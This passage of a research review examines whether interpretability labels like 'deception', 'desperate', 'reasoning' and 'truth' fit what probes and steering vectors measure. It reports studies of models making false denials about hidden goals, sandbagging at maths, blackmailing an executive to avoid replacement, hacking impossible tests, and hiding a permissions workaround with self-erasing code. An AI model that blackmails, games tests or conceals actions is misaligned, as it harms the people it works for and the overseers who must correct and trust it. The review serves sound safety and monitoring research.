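Gupta and colleagues also describe how Summerfield and colleagues compare studies of AI "scheming" to the attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers in both fields credit their subjects with human traits, rely on anecdotes and use mental vocabulary that their evidence doesn't justify. In the best-known ape study, the psychologist Herbert Terrace concluded that Nim, a chimpanzee he had taught to sign, was mostly copying his teachers. Similarly, a model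 that lies after researchers assign it the role of a liar may mostly be playing the part it was given.

The history of animal research also suggests a reply. Biologists kept studying deception in animals, and Smith and colleagues cite work that documents sophisticated social deception in primates and ravens. They expect strategic deception to be identifiable in AI systems too, if it occurs. They propose changing what the model has reason to believe about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match, which resembles the test with the sceptical owner.

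Gupta and colleagues consider a more urgent objection, that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous. People have used calls for more evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues answer that weak evidence can justify precautions, as long as nobody presents it as strong. By that standard, a feature with a doubtful "deception" label could still justify reading a transcript more closely, but not reporting that the model lied.

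Better examples might still not lead to a single "deception" feature. Smith and colleagues expect each of a model's simpler forms of deception to have its own mechanism. They also point out that interrogators catch some human liars because lying tends to be stressful, although people can lie calmly and be stressed while telling the truth. A probe could likewise succeed by detecting something that often accompanies deception, but it would then miss any lie without it.

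### When the same denial is a lie from only one model

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of intention by looking only for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief: the context clearly establishes a fact, the model answers consistently until someone puts pressure on it, or researchers have trained it on material that it could only learn by taking something to be true.

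They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in which the context alone nearly always shows whether a statement is false, and trained probes on it. They then tested the probes on statements whose truth a reader couldn't judge from the transcript. For example, two models denied having the same hidden goal, which researchers had given to only one of them. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. A probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

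A probe that responded only to the text couldn't have done this, so the response reading doesn't fully explain the result. The activations carry information about the model itself that conflicts with its output. This is the best evidence so far for any part of the state reading, specifically the contrary belief. It leaves open whether there is also an intent to mislead.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of honest answers. It flagged only 2% of the denials to free customers, even though they came from the same model. The team suggests that the model takes on a different persona with free customers, and that this persona doesn't believe it has the goal.

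That explanation may be correct, but if we count a lie whenever the probe fires and a sincere belief whenever it doesn't, no result could show that the probe was wrong. The team provides better evidence from a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The probe was poor at recognising the model's false denials, with an AUROC of 0.63, but the score rose to 0.93 when the team added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation. This fits their explanation that the model had not believed it had the goal until it was given the evidence.

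A much simpler method worked about as well as the probe. The team asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. Information about the false denials therefore affected the models' outputs, and a probe could also detect it. Removing the probe's direction and measuring the change in these answers would show whether the models use that direction.

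### Claims of consciousness

A feature's label matters most when an argument depends on it. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked models to focus continuously on their own focus, then asked about their experience. Most almost always described having one. Except for Claude 4 Opus, the models rarely did so after writing about Roman history or consciousness in general.

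Berg and colleagues tested whether this was role-play by steering Llama 3.3 70B with six Goodfire features, whose labels included "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each trial they turned two to four of the features up or down together, then asked the model whether it was conscious. The answer was yes in 96% of trials with the features turned down and 16% with them turned up.

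If the models' claims to have experiences were an act, the paper argues, strengthening the role-play features should have produced more of them. Since it produced fewer, the models may be role-playing when they *deny* having experiences. This argument assumes that the features' labels are correct. If the right label were "guarded answers about oneself", the same results would show that a less guarded model is more willing to continue in the style of the conversation, which had been about inner focus from the start.

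Two of these labels also appear in the game studies, which used the same model and features from the same company. Turning the "tactical deception" feature all the way down didn't stop Llama from lying about its team. "Acts of deception and dishonesty" was among the best detectors of impostors, but steering with the best detectors didn't make the impostors honest. Berg and colleagues steered several features at once, which may work better. Still, the games measured lying, and their results count against the role reading that the argument requires.

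Their truthfulness check is the best support for the labels. They applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, and it scored higher with them turned down in 28 of 29 categories. The features therefore affect more than talk about consciousness. The result also counts against the simple rival explanation that turning the features down makes the model agree with whatever the question suggests, because a model that did this should have repeated more of the misconceptions.

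But the check compares two steered models with each other. Without the unsteered model's score, we can't tell whether turning the features down made the model more truthful or turning them up made it less truthful. Strong steering caused hallucinations in the impostors, and a similar effect could explain the lower score here. Steering with random features at the same strength would help rule this out.

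Berg and colleagues also considered whether the steering weakened the model's safety training in general. They found little change in its willingness to produce violent or sexual content, which makes that unlikely. But developers often train models specifically to deny being conscious, and Berg and colleagues accept that the steering may have partly undone that training. If so, it could be fair to call such a denial role-play, in the sense that the model is repeating what it was trained to say, but the denial could still be true.

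The questions in TruthfulQA have known answers, which the model could have learned from its training text. Nobody knows whether Llama is conscious, and the model may not have any information about it either. If it doesn't, features that make it more accurate about popular misconceptions would not make it more accurate about its own experience.

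## Do "emotion" vectors name emotions or situations?

There is no ground truth for checking claims about a model's emotions, and psychologists disagree about what emotion words name even in people. Basic-emotion theories, which Paul Ekman did most to popularise, treat fear, anger, disgust and a few others as inherited responses, each with its own triggers, facial expression and bodily changes. On this view, fear is a single kind of state, and different cases of it should look alike in the brain. Lisa Feldman Barrett's constructionist theory holds instead that the brain assembles each emotion as it arises from bodily sensations, memories and concepts learned from a culture, so fear of a bear and fear of an exam may have little in common besides being called fear.

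Goldenberg and Gross argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that brain scans mostly support Barrett. Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues pooled earlier imaging studies in 2012 and found no emotion that consistently and specifically activated any one brain region. Satpute and colleagues later found that the brain's response to the same emotion varies across people and occasions.

Defenders of basic emotions reply that an emotion could have its own pattern of activity across many brain regions, which a search for single regions would miss. Classifiers trained on such patterns have distinguished emotions better than chance. But a classifier can succeed by picking up on the pictures people saw in the scanner rather than their emotions. Menuet and colleagues, for example, found that their decoder confused emotions with faces. Constructionists add that, like the average family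 with 1.9 children, a pattern can hold on average without appearing in any single case.

### How Anthropic built 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, 12 on each of 100 topics. The model was told not to use the word or its synonyms, and to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and "situational context".

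The team then averaged the activations over the stories for each word, skipping the first 49 tokens of every story because the emotion might not be clear yet. If $\bar{x}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its vector is

$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar{x}_k$$

Some of what remained was unrelated to emotion. To reduce it, the team recorded activations on neutral dialogues in which a person asks an AI for help. They then removed each vector's components along the directions in which these activations varied most, using enough directions to account for half the variance. The main findings also held without this step.

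Averaging produces one vector per emotion word, however much the 1,200 stories differ, so a single vector for fear is no evidence that fear is uniform inside the model. The same subtraction applied to Barrett's varied human cases would also produce one vector. This weakens Goldenberg and Gross's objection that a single consistent vector for fear fits badly with how variable fear is in the human brain.

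The vectors responded to suitable text that the team had not used to build them. The "desperate" vector was active on a message from someone with no job, no savings and an eviction notice, although the message named no feeling. The vector also directly raised the probability of the words "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt".

In another message, a user felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The user was not terrified, and the researchers interpreted the activity as reflecting the model's assessment of the situation.

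### Do the vectors affect what the model prefers?

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and had the model choose between the two in every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

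Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. The team then steered on the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with its rival would win about 77% of choices with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference predicted its steering effect well ($r = 0.85$).

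The vectors influence the model's choices, but it is harder to say whether they do so as emotions of the model. The team added them to the words that described the activity, at half the usual length of an activation, which is a large change. The "hostile" vector might have made a harmless activity read like a hostile one, and the model might then have turned it down for the same reason it turns down fraud.

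### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The team also steered the model in high-pressure scenarios. In one, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's email assistant. Emails in its inbox revealed that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The team used an early version because the final one recognised such scenarios as tests too often for the results to be useful. In another scenario, the final model had to write code for tests that no legitimate solution could pass. Getting round such tests instead of admitting failure is called reward hacking.

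One coding task required a function that added up 100,000 numbers faster than Python can. The numbers in the tests happened to be evenly spaced. A hacking solution checked ten of them for this pattern, then applied a formula that works only if the whole list follows it, so it would have given wrong sums for many other lists.

The table gives the rates of misbehaviour for the blackmail scenario and this coding task, with a steering strength of 5% of the usual activation length:

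| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the rate of hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from the "desperate" vector to about 70% with equally strong steering towards it.

The model's text sounded desperate in the blackmail test, where one steered response called the threat "my only chance to survive". But in the coding task, the model explained its hack in a composed, technical tone when steered towards "desperate". Steering away from "calm" also led to hacking, this time with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

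Steering towards "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the label "desperate" predicts something that a vaguer label such as "unhappy" would not. Slight steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering reduced it because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with. Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic. When steered towards "loving", it told a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters to treat this as a gift.

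### A map of emotions without a lasting mood

Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and by arousal, from quiet to intense. The 171 vectors have a similar arrangement. The direction along which they differ most accounts for 26% of their variance and has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The next accounts for 15% and has a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated these correlations using the 45 words that also appeared in a human study.

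They don't find the result surprising, since a much simpler program might find the same map in the stories or in the words alone. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) points out that researchers had identified feeling as a leading dimension of meaning in human language long before language models existed. The map therefore shows that the vectors carry emotional meaning, which the model could have learned from language, but it gives little reason to think the model has emotions.

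The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, so "calm" can be inactive during a user's frantic message and active during the reply. By contrast, a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

The team looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The classifier chose among 15 emotions and was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and the team suspects it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form these methods miss. Alternatively, the model may be able to respond consistently without storing a mood, because its attention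 heads give it access to earlier text.

The model uses one set of vectors for the emotions of the current speaker and another for those of the other speaker. Both sets stayed much the same when the team replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the vectors are not specific to Claude.

### What "functional emotions" claims

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has *functional emotions*. They mean that abstract representations of emotion concepts produce patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. They explicitly do not claim that the model feels anything or that its mechanisms resemble those in the brain. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares functional emotions with a laptop's memory, which stores and retrieves information without any experience of remembering.

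The comparison works if we agree on what emotions do, as we roughly agree on what memory does. Goldenberg and Gross think the definition leaves out half of what emotions do. In their view, an emotion involves interpreting a situation and then reorganising how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They see partial evidence of interpretation in Claude but no reorganisation, and conclude that the vectors represent the meanings of emotion words.

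They are right that the study did not show any narrowing of attention, but they also claim that none occurs. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, treats such effects as untested. People in a bad mood, for instance, tend to interpret ambiguous events pessimistically. Williams suggests steering a model with emotion vectors and checking whether it does the same with ambiguous sentences.

This debate is about what else a state must do to count as an emotion. A more basic doubt is whether the vectors represent emotion at all.

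### Narrowing options or desperation?

Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, raised this doubt within weeks of the study. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model may organise its activations around features of situations, such as how tight the constraints are, whether someone is watching, how many actions are available and whether the consequences can be undone. These features correlate with emotion words because people describe situations in emotional language. The "desperate" vector might then represent an agent running out of options.

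A simple case shows why the stories could not rule this out. Let $s$ measure how few options a character has, from 0 to 10, and suppose that the network represents this and nothing about emotion. Its activation on a story is

$$x = s\,u + \varepsilon$$

where $u$ is a fixed direction and $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to the label. Now subtract the average over all stories from the average over the "desperate" ones. The noise averages out, leaving

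$$v_{\text{desperate}} = (\bar{s}_{\text{desperate}} - \bar{s}_{\text{all}})\,u$$

If $s$ averages 8 for desperate characters and 3 for all characters, the "desperate" vector is $5u$. If $s$ averages 1 for calm characters, the "calm" vector is $-2u$. The two vectors point in opposite directions, as we would expect of opposite emotions, although this network represents neither emotion. The "desperate" vector would also be active on new stories about desperate people, and steering with that vector would increase cheating if the network cheats more when $s$ is high.

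A real model could represent both. Suppose that $x = s\,u + e\,w + \varepsilon$, where $e$ is how desperate the character feels and $w$ is a direction perpendicular to $u$. If the desperate stories are 4 units above average on $s$ and 3 on $e$, subtraction gives

$$v_{\text{desperate}} = 4u + 3w$$

This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for the situation and 0.6 with the direction for the emotion. Steering with it changes both, so we can't tell from the result which one affected the behaviour.

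Two of the study's controls may not prevent this problem. The stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the "desperate" vector can't simply represent eviction notices. But a desperate tenant probably has nowhere to go, while a relieved tenant may have found a better flat. The team also removed the directions that varied most in neutral dialogues, but people who ask an AI for routine help are rarely trapped, so a direction for being trapped would mostly remain.

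The ban on emotion words may even have made the confusion worse, because writers who can't name a feeling have to convey it partly through events. Some of the 171 words, such as "stuck" and "trapped", describe situations as much as feelings. Peiris says Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the settings may partly confound their vectors, but argues that the problem affects any method that starts from human emotion words.

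### What happened when Claude Mythos Preview got stuck

Peiris draws most of the evidence from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the behaviour and activations of a more capable model. In one episode, the model had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector became more active as its attempts failed. The activity dropped when the model settled for the trivial case of setting the variables to zero, and rose again when it briefly questioned whether this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then became more active as it presented its final proof, which was wrong.

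Peiris finds it odd that satisfaction would accompany a wrong answer, and thinks the vectors were tracking whether the model had a way forward. But the episode also fits the emotion reading, since people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, and someone who has been stuck for hours may be relieved to hand in anything.

In another episode, a tool the model needed returned nothing, and the model tried it 847 times. "Frustrated" was most active early on, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose at the end, as the model wrote and rewrote an apology. The model's situation got steadily worse, so a single variable that tracks narrowing options would not produce all three patterns. Several situational variables might, but the vectors might also be responding to emotional language in the model's own text, which included code comments such as "# This is getting desperate".

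The preference results give Peiris better support. Anthropic repeated the comparison of tasks with Mythos Preview and asked the question in several ways. The model's answers had their highest positive correlation with the "awestruck" vector (0.50) when it was asked which task it would prefer, and with the "desperate" vector (0.48) when it was asked which task would be most helpful. The tasks included a plea from a desperate business owner who had missed a loan deadline while in hospital. People like this need help most, so the "desperate" vector probably reflected their circumstances or feelings rather than any desperation in the model.

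Peiris also reports experiments from the system card in which steering towards pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common and steering towards unpleasant ones made them rarer. This seems to conflict with the finding that desperation leads to cheating, but only if we treat unpleasant emotions as one group. Williams cites a study in which fearful people made pessimistic judgements and angry people made optimistic ones. Similarly, steering towards "paranoid" could easily make a model hesitate where steering towards "desperate" makes it rush.

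Peiris anticipates this answer and objects that a theory with a separate emotion for every result is hard to refute. That is fair, but the objection applies equally to a theory with a separate situation for every result. For example, saying that the model does whatever suits an "agent with a clear path" explains a destructive action only after someone has decided that the agent had a clear path.

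A more informative destructive-action result is that a vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as vectors for unpleasant emotions. This is close to a rival-vocabulary control, and the emotion label did no better than the personality label. Peiris thinks both kinds of vector put the model into a cautious, risk-aware context. They could also work in different ways, since people double-check their work out of fear or out of pride.

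Peiris's remaining argument is that if desperation had caused Sonnet 4.5's reward hacking, the text should have sounded desperate, but it was composed. But desperate people can write politely, and the same vector made the blackmail text frantic. Composed text makes such behaviour harder to catch by reading transcripts, but it does little to show whether the vector represents an emotion or a situation.

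Peiris also suggests that steering towards "calm" could change a model's tone without changing what it does, and describes the desperation result as an example. But in the coding task, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the behaviour changed and the tone did not. Steering towards "calm" also reduced both blackmail and hacking. The situational reading is compatible with this reduction, because a "calm" vector of $-2u$ would change the situation the network represents.

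### Can a vector stand for both?

Emotions and situations are hard to separate because emotions are partly assessments of situations. Appraisal theories, which Goldenberg and Gross draw on, hold that people judge whether an event is new, matters to them and is within their control, and that these judgements determine their emotion. People feel desperate, roughly, when something matters a great deal and they can do almost nothing about it. A network might represent that combination as a single variable and take more extreme actions as its value rose. "Desperate" and "running out of options that matter" would then be two names for that variable. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* describes emotion concepts as a compact vocabulary that covers situations, feelings and behaviour together.

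The definition of functional emotions is also broad enough to include much of what Peiris proposes, since it requires an abstract representation that covers the many circumstances and behaviours linked to an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues also say that other factors, some of them not human-like, probably contribute to blackmail and reward hacking. The remaining disagreement is about what emotion vectors leave out. If a situational variable that matters for safety is perpendicular to all 171 vectors, a monitor built from them will not detect it.

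Some states may fit neither emotion words nor descriptions of situations. *When emotion descriptors fail* argues that certain emotion vectors serve purposes with no clear human counterpart, and gives the example of reward hacking, but students who cheat in exams are a fairly close counterpart. A better example is what Anthropic calls answer thrashing, in which Mythos Preview repeatedly tries to write one word and produces another. In 40 such cases, the vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" became more active at the first mistake and returned to normal once the model recovered. "Outraged" may be the nearest of the 171 words, but few people have been in that situation.

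### Running both sets of tools on the same episodes

Peiris proposes a test that would need no new episodes. The system card describes two cases in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one, it got round a permissions limit with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer would look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed both cases with sparse-autoencoder features, including ones labelled for concealment and avoiding suspicion, and with a tool that describes activations in words, but did not report the emotion vectors for either case.

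If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, emotion-based monitoring would miss this kind of behaviour. That would be useful to know and should take little effort to check. But it wouldn't show what the "desperate" vector stands for when the model is stuck, because someone who hides a mistake calmly may not feel any relevant emotion.

Peiris also suggests looking at sparse-autoencoder features during the failed proofs. If features for reward hacking became active before the "desperate" vector did, desperation would seem less likely to be the cause. The steering results would still show that adding the vector can cause hacking, so the timing would be evidence only about these episodes.

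The linear example suggests a more direct test, which is to write stories in which emotion and situation vary independently:

| | Few options | Many options |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | A tenant with no money begs the landlord for another week | A tenant with savings panics over an eviction notice |
| Calm | A tenant with no money quietly packs her things | A tenant with savings reads through adverts for flats |

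With equal numbers of stories in each cell, subtracting the calm row from the desperate row cancels $s$ and leaves a multiple of $w$. Subtracting the right-hand column from the left cancels $e$ and leaves a multiple of $u$. Researchers could then steer with each vector at the same strength on the impossible coding tasks. If only the vector for few options increased hacking, Peiris would be right about the cause. If only the vector for desperation did, that would be strong evidence for the original label. The two vectors might also turn out to be nearly the same, which would mean the model doesn't distinguish desperation from having few options, and there would be little point in arguing over which label is correct.

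No research paper seems to have reported running Peiris's test or replied to it directly. Williams, writing in October 2026, also suggests that the vectors may be more like beliefs about what a character feels. An actor keeps track of a character's pain without being in pain, and the model uses the same vectors for users, fictional people and its own replies. On this reading, the emotion words still apply, but the emotions need not be the model's. The reading also fits the "desperate" result for helpful tasks, where the desperate person was the user.

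Researchers can also look for a situational variable without using any emotion words. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only "+1" or "−1" as feedback. For paragraphs from just after the player had worked out the rule, they subtracted the activations before the point where the rule was satisfied from the activations after it. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the resulting direction also tracked success on other tasks. It was less active when the model abandoned an approach to a mathematics problem, and more active on working code than on code with errors. Steering towards low values made the model express self-doubt and change its approach more often.

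Two members of the emotion team, Kauvar and Lindsey, worked on this study. The direction it found is a natural alternative to "desperate", because a model that keeps failing presumably scores low on it. A related result suggests that such a direction may overlap only slightly with the emotion vectors. Williams reports that Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained a model to navigate a maze and found a direction for how well it was doing relative to its goals. Good and bad outcomes fell on the expected sides of the emotion vectors' valence direction, but the cosine similarity between that direction and the one from the maze was only 0.12.

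But valence is a broad average over all the emotions, and "desperate" might be closer to low value than valence is. Researchers could compute the "desperate" and low-value vectors in one model and steer with each on coding tasks that can't be solved. If low value increased cheating as much as "desperate" does, the label "unlikely to succeed" would predict the cheating just as well without mentioning an emotion.

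## Do "reasoning" and "truth" labels hold up under test?

The label "truth" is easier to test than an emotion label because anyone can check whether a statement like "Paris is in France" is true. Researchers have also tried to refute the label "reasoning" by writing text that should activate a reasoning feature and text that should not.

### Three requirements for a reasoning feature

Many language models write out their steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Several teams had looked for features that are more active on such text than on ordinary text, and called them reasoning features. But written-out reasoning is also full of words like "wait", "but" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether the features respond to the reasoning or to the words. They require three things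 of a genuine reasoning feature:

1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
2. Phrases such as "therefore" do not activate it in text without reasoning.
3. It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

To find candidates, they took worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, reasoned answers to general questions, and ordinary web text, all cut into pieces of 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation on each piece and computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread $s$ within the groups:

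$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on web text}}{s}$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The researchers kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection. The average $d$ in each set was between 0.68 and 1.04, so these features did distinguish the two kinds of text.

Ma and colleagues then found the tokens that most activated each candidate and inserted them into web text. They put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced existing words with them, and they also tried short phrases. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active, depending on the combination.

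That range includes small effects and uses only the result from the most effective way of inserting tokens for each feature. In the main results, between 23% and 66% of candidates showed a large effect. A feature that responds to "therefore" could also respond to reasoning without that word, so this test alone does not show that the candidates don't respond to reasoning.

### The search for counterexamples

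Ma and colleagues gave 248 of the features that had passed the insertion test to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. Gemini guessed what each feature responded to, then wrote text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it activated the feature to at least half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted against the feature if it produced less than 5% of that maximum.

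None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or academic phrases such as "We are given".

A long enough search for counterexamples may find some even for a good label. Running the same search on the coffee feature that also responded to Japanese would show how often a good label passes. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and then judged the same features. But a feature that loses 95% of its activity when the wording changes and the reasoning stays the same is a poor candidate for the label "reasoning", whoever wrote the paraphrase.

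A small steering experiment adds little evidence. Strengthening three of the features one at a time lowered accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, but these are not. Two of the results are below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steering may simply have disrupted the model's answers.

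### Reasoning without a reasoning feature

The sparsity penalty gives one reason why an autoencoder might find the typical words and miss the reasoning. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a cue, such as "wait", with a strength of 3 along one direction. Suppose the rest of the activation is just as large in total but spread over 100 perpendicular directions, with a strength of 0.3 along each (since $100 \times 0.3^2 = 3^2$). If the dictionary has a feature of length one for every direction, the strength that minimises error plus penalty is

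$$f_i = \max(0,\; h_i - \lambda/2)$$

where $h_i$ is the activation's strength along direction $i$. With $\lambda = 1$, the cue keeps a strength of 2.5 and the other 100 features drop to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the recovered share of the spread-out part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

The proof assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, an autoencoder could learn it as easily as it learns the words typical of reasoning. The proof therefore explains how features for those words could get the label "reasoning" if reasoning is spread out, but it isn't evidence that it is.

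Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning may be distributed over many features or stored in a nonlinear form. Reasoning could also be the way one feature leads to another. If Claude 3 Sonnet got from Kobe Bryant to "Sacramento" by way of Los Angeles and California, it drew an inference, even though every feature it used was about basketball or geography. To test this, researchers could replace the activity for California with activity for Texas and see whether the answer changes to Austin.

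### How the word "not" defeated a truth detector

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to recognise true statements from a model's activations. They used 6,084 statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", on six subjects. They tested each probe on a subject it had not seen, so that it could not succeed by learning about only one subject.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, a Meta model, and then added the word "not". Their results on three layers were:

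| Test statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts, after training that included the original facts and negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only correlates with truth in the training statements. The probes were wrong more than half the time, while a probe with no relevant information would be right about half the time. This suggests that they may have been responding to something that adding "not" doesn't change, such as whether the Earth is associated with orbiting the Sun.

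Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found better evidence for the "truth" label. In larger models, a direction separated true statements from false ones and often carried over to new kinds of statement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that uses only the wording. When both were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes scored 0.97 and the wording classifier 0.49, about the same as guessing. But probes trained on "larger than" statements scored only 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in a model with 13 billion parameters, and 0.55 in one with 70 billion.

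### One direction for truth and one for the claim without "not"

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. For statements of one type, with average activation $\mu$, they model the activation as

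$$x = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation:

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last column shows whether the claim would be true without the "not". This value, like the colour of an Othello disc, is a product of two simpler variables.

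A probe trained only on affirmative statements will find roughly $t_G + t_P$, because the two always agree there. Among negated statements, truth lies along $t_G - t_P$. If the directions are perpendicular, a true negated statement gets the score

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

When $t_P$ is the longer direction, this is negative and the probe classifies the true statement as false. The model therefore explains accuracy below 50%, which the hypothesis that the probe learned nothing about truth would not.

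According to an online summary of *Truth is Universal*, a classifier built on this account correctly classified 94% of simple statements. It also detected lies with 95% accuracy in 52 scenarios that were more realistic, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. When a reader asked whether $t_G$ is a basic feature of the model or a mixture of others, Bürger replied that a mixture could not be ruled out.

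### What happens at other layers and on harder questions

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the only layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. After that, the general direction explained more. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements misclassified almost every negated statement, as the formula predicts when $t_P$ is longer.

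Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of its truth directions. Plausibly, the model first determines whether Paris and France belong together, then accounts for the "not". If so, both directions are part of a single computation.

They also found that, surprisingly, a probe trained at layer 25 on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" recognised true statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. Probes did much worse when checking a statement required several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on lists of five reached 0.82.

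Some of these failures may not count against the label. A small model may be unable to check a long sum while reading it, and a probe for what the model represents as true can't then be expected to classify the sum correctly. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes' outputs with the models' own answers, which would help show which failures came from the model and which from the probe.

Representing truth can help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. In such text, though, "from a reliable source" would describe the direction that separates them about as well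 as "true".

### Truth against likelihood and obedience

Later papers considered specific alternatives to the "truth" label. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, tested three other alternatives by writing examples in which truth and the alternative predict opposite results.

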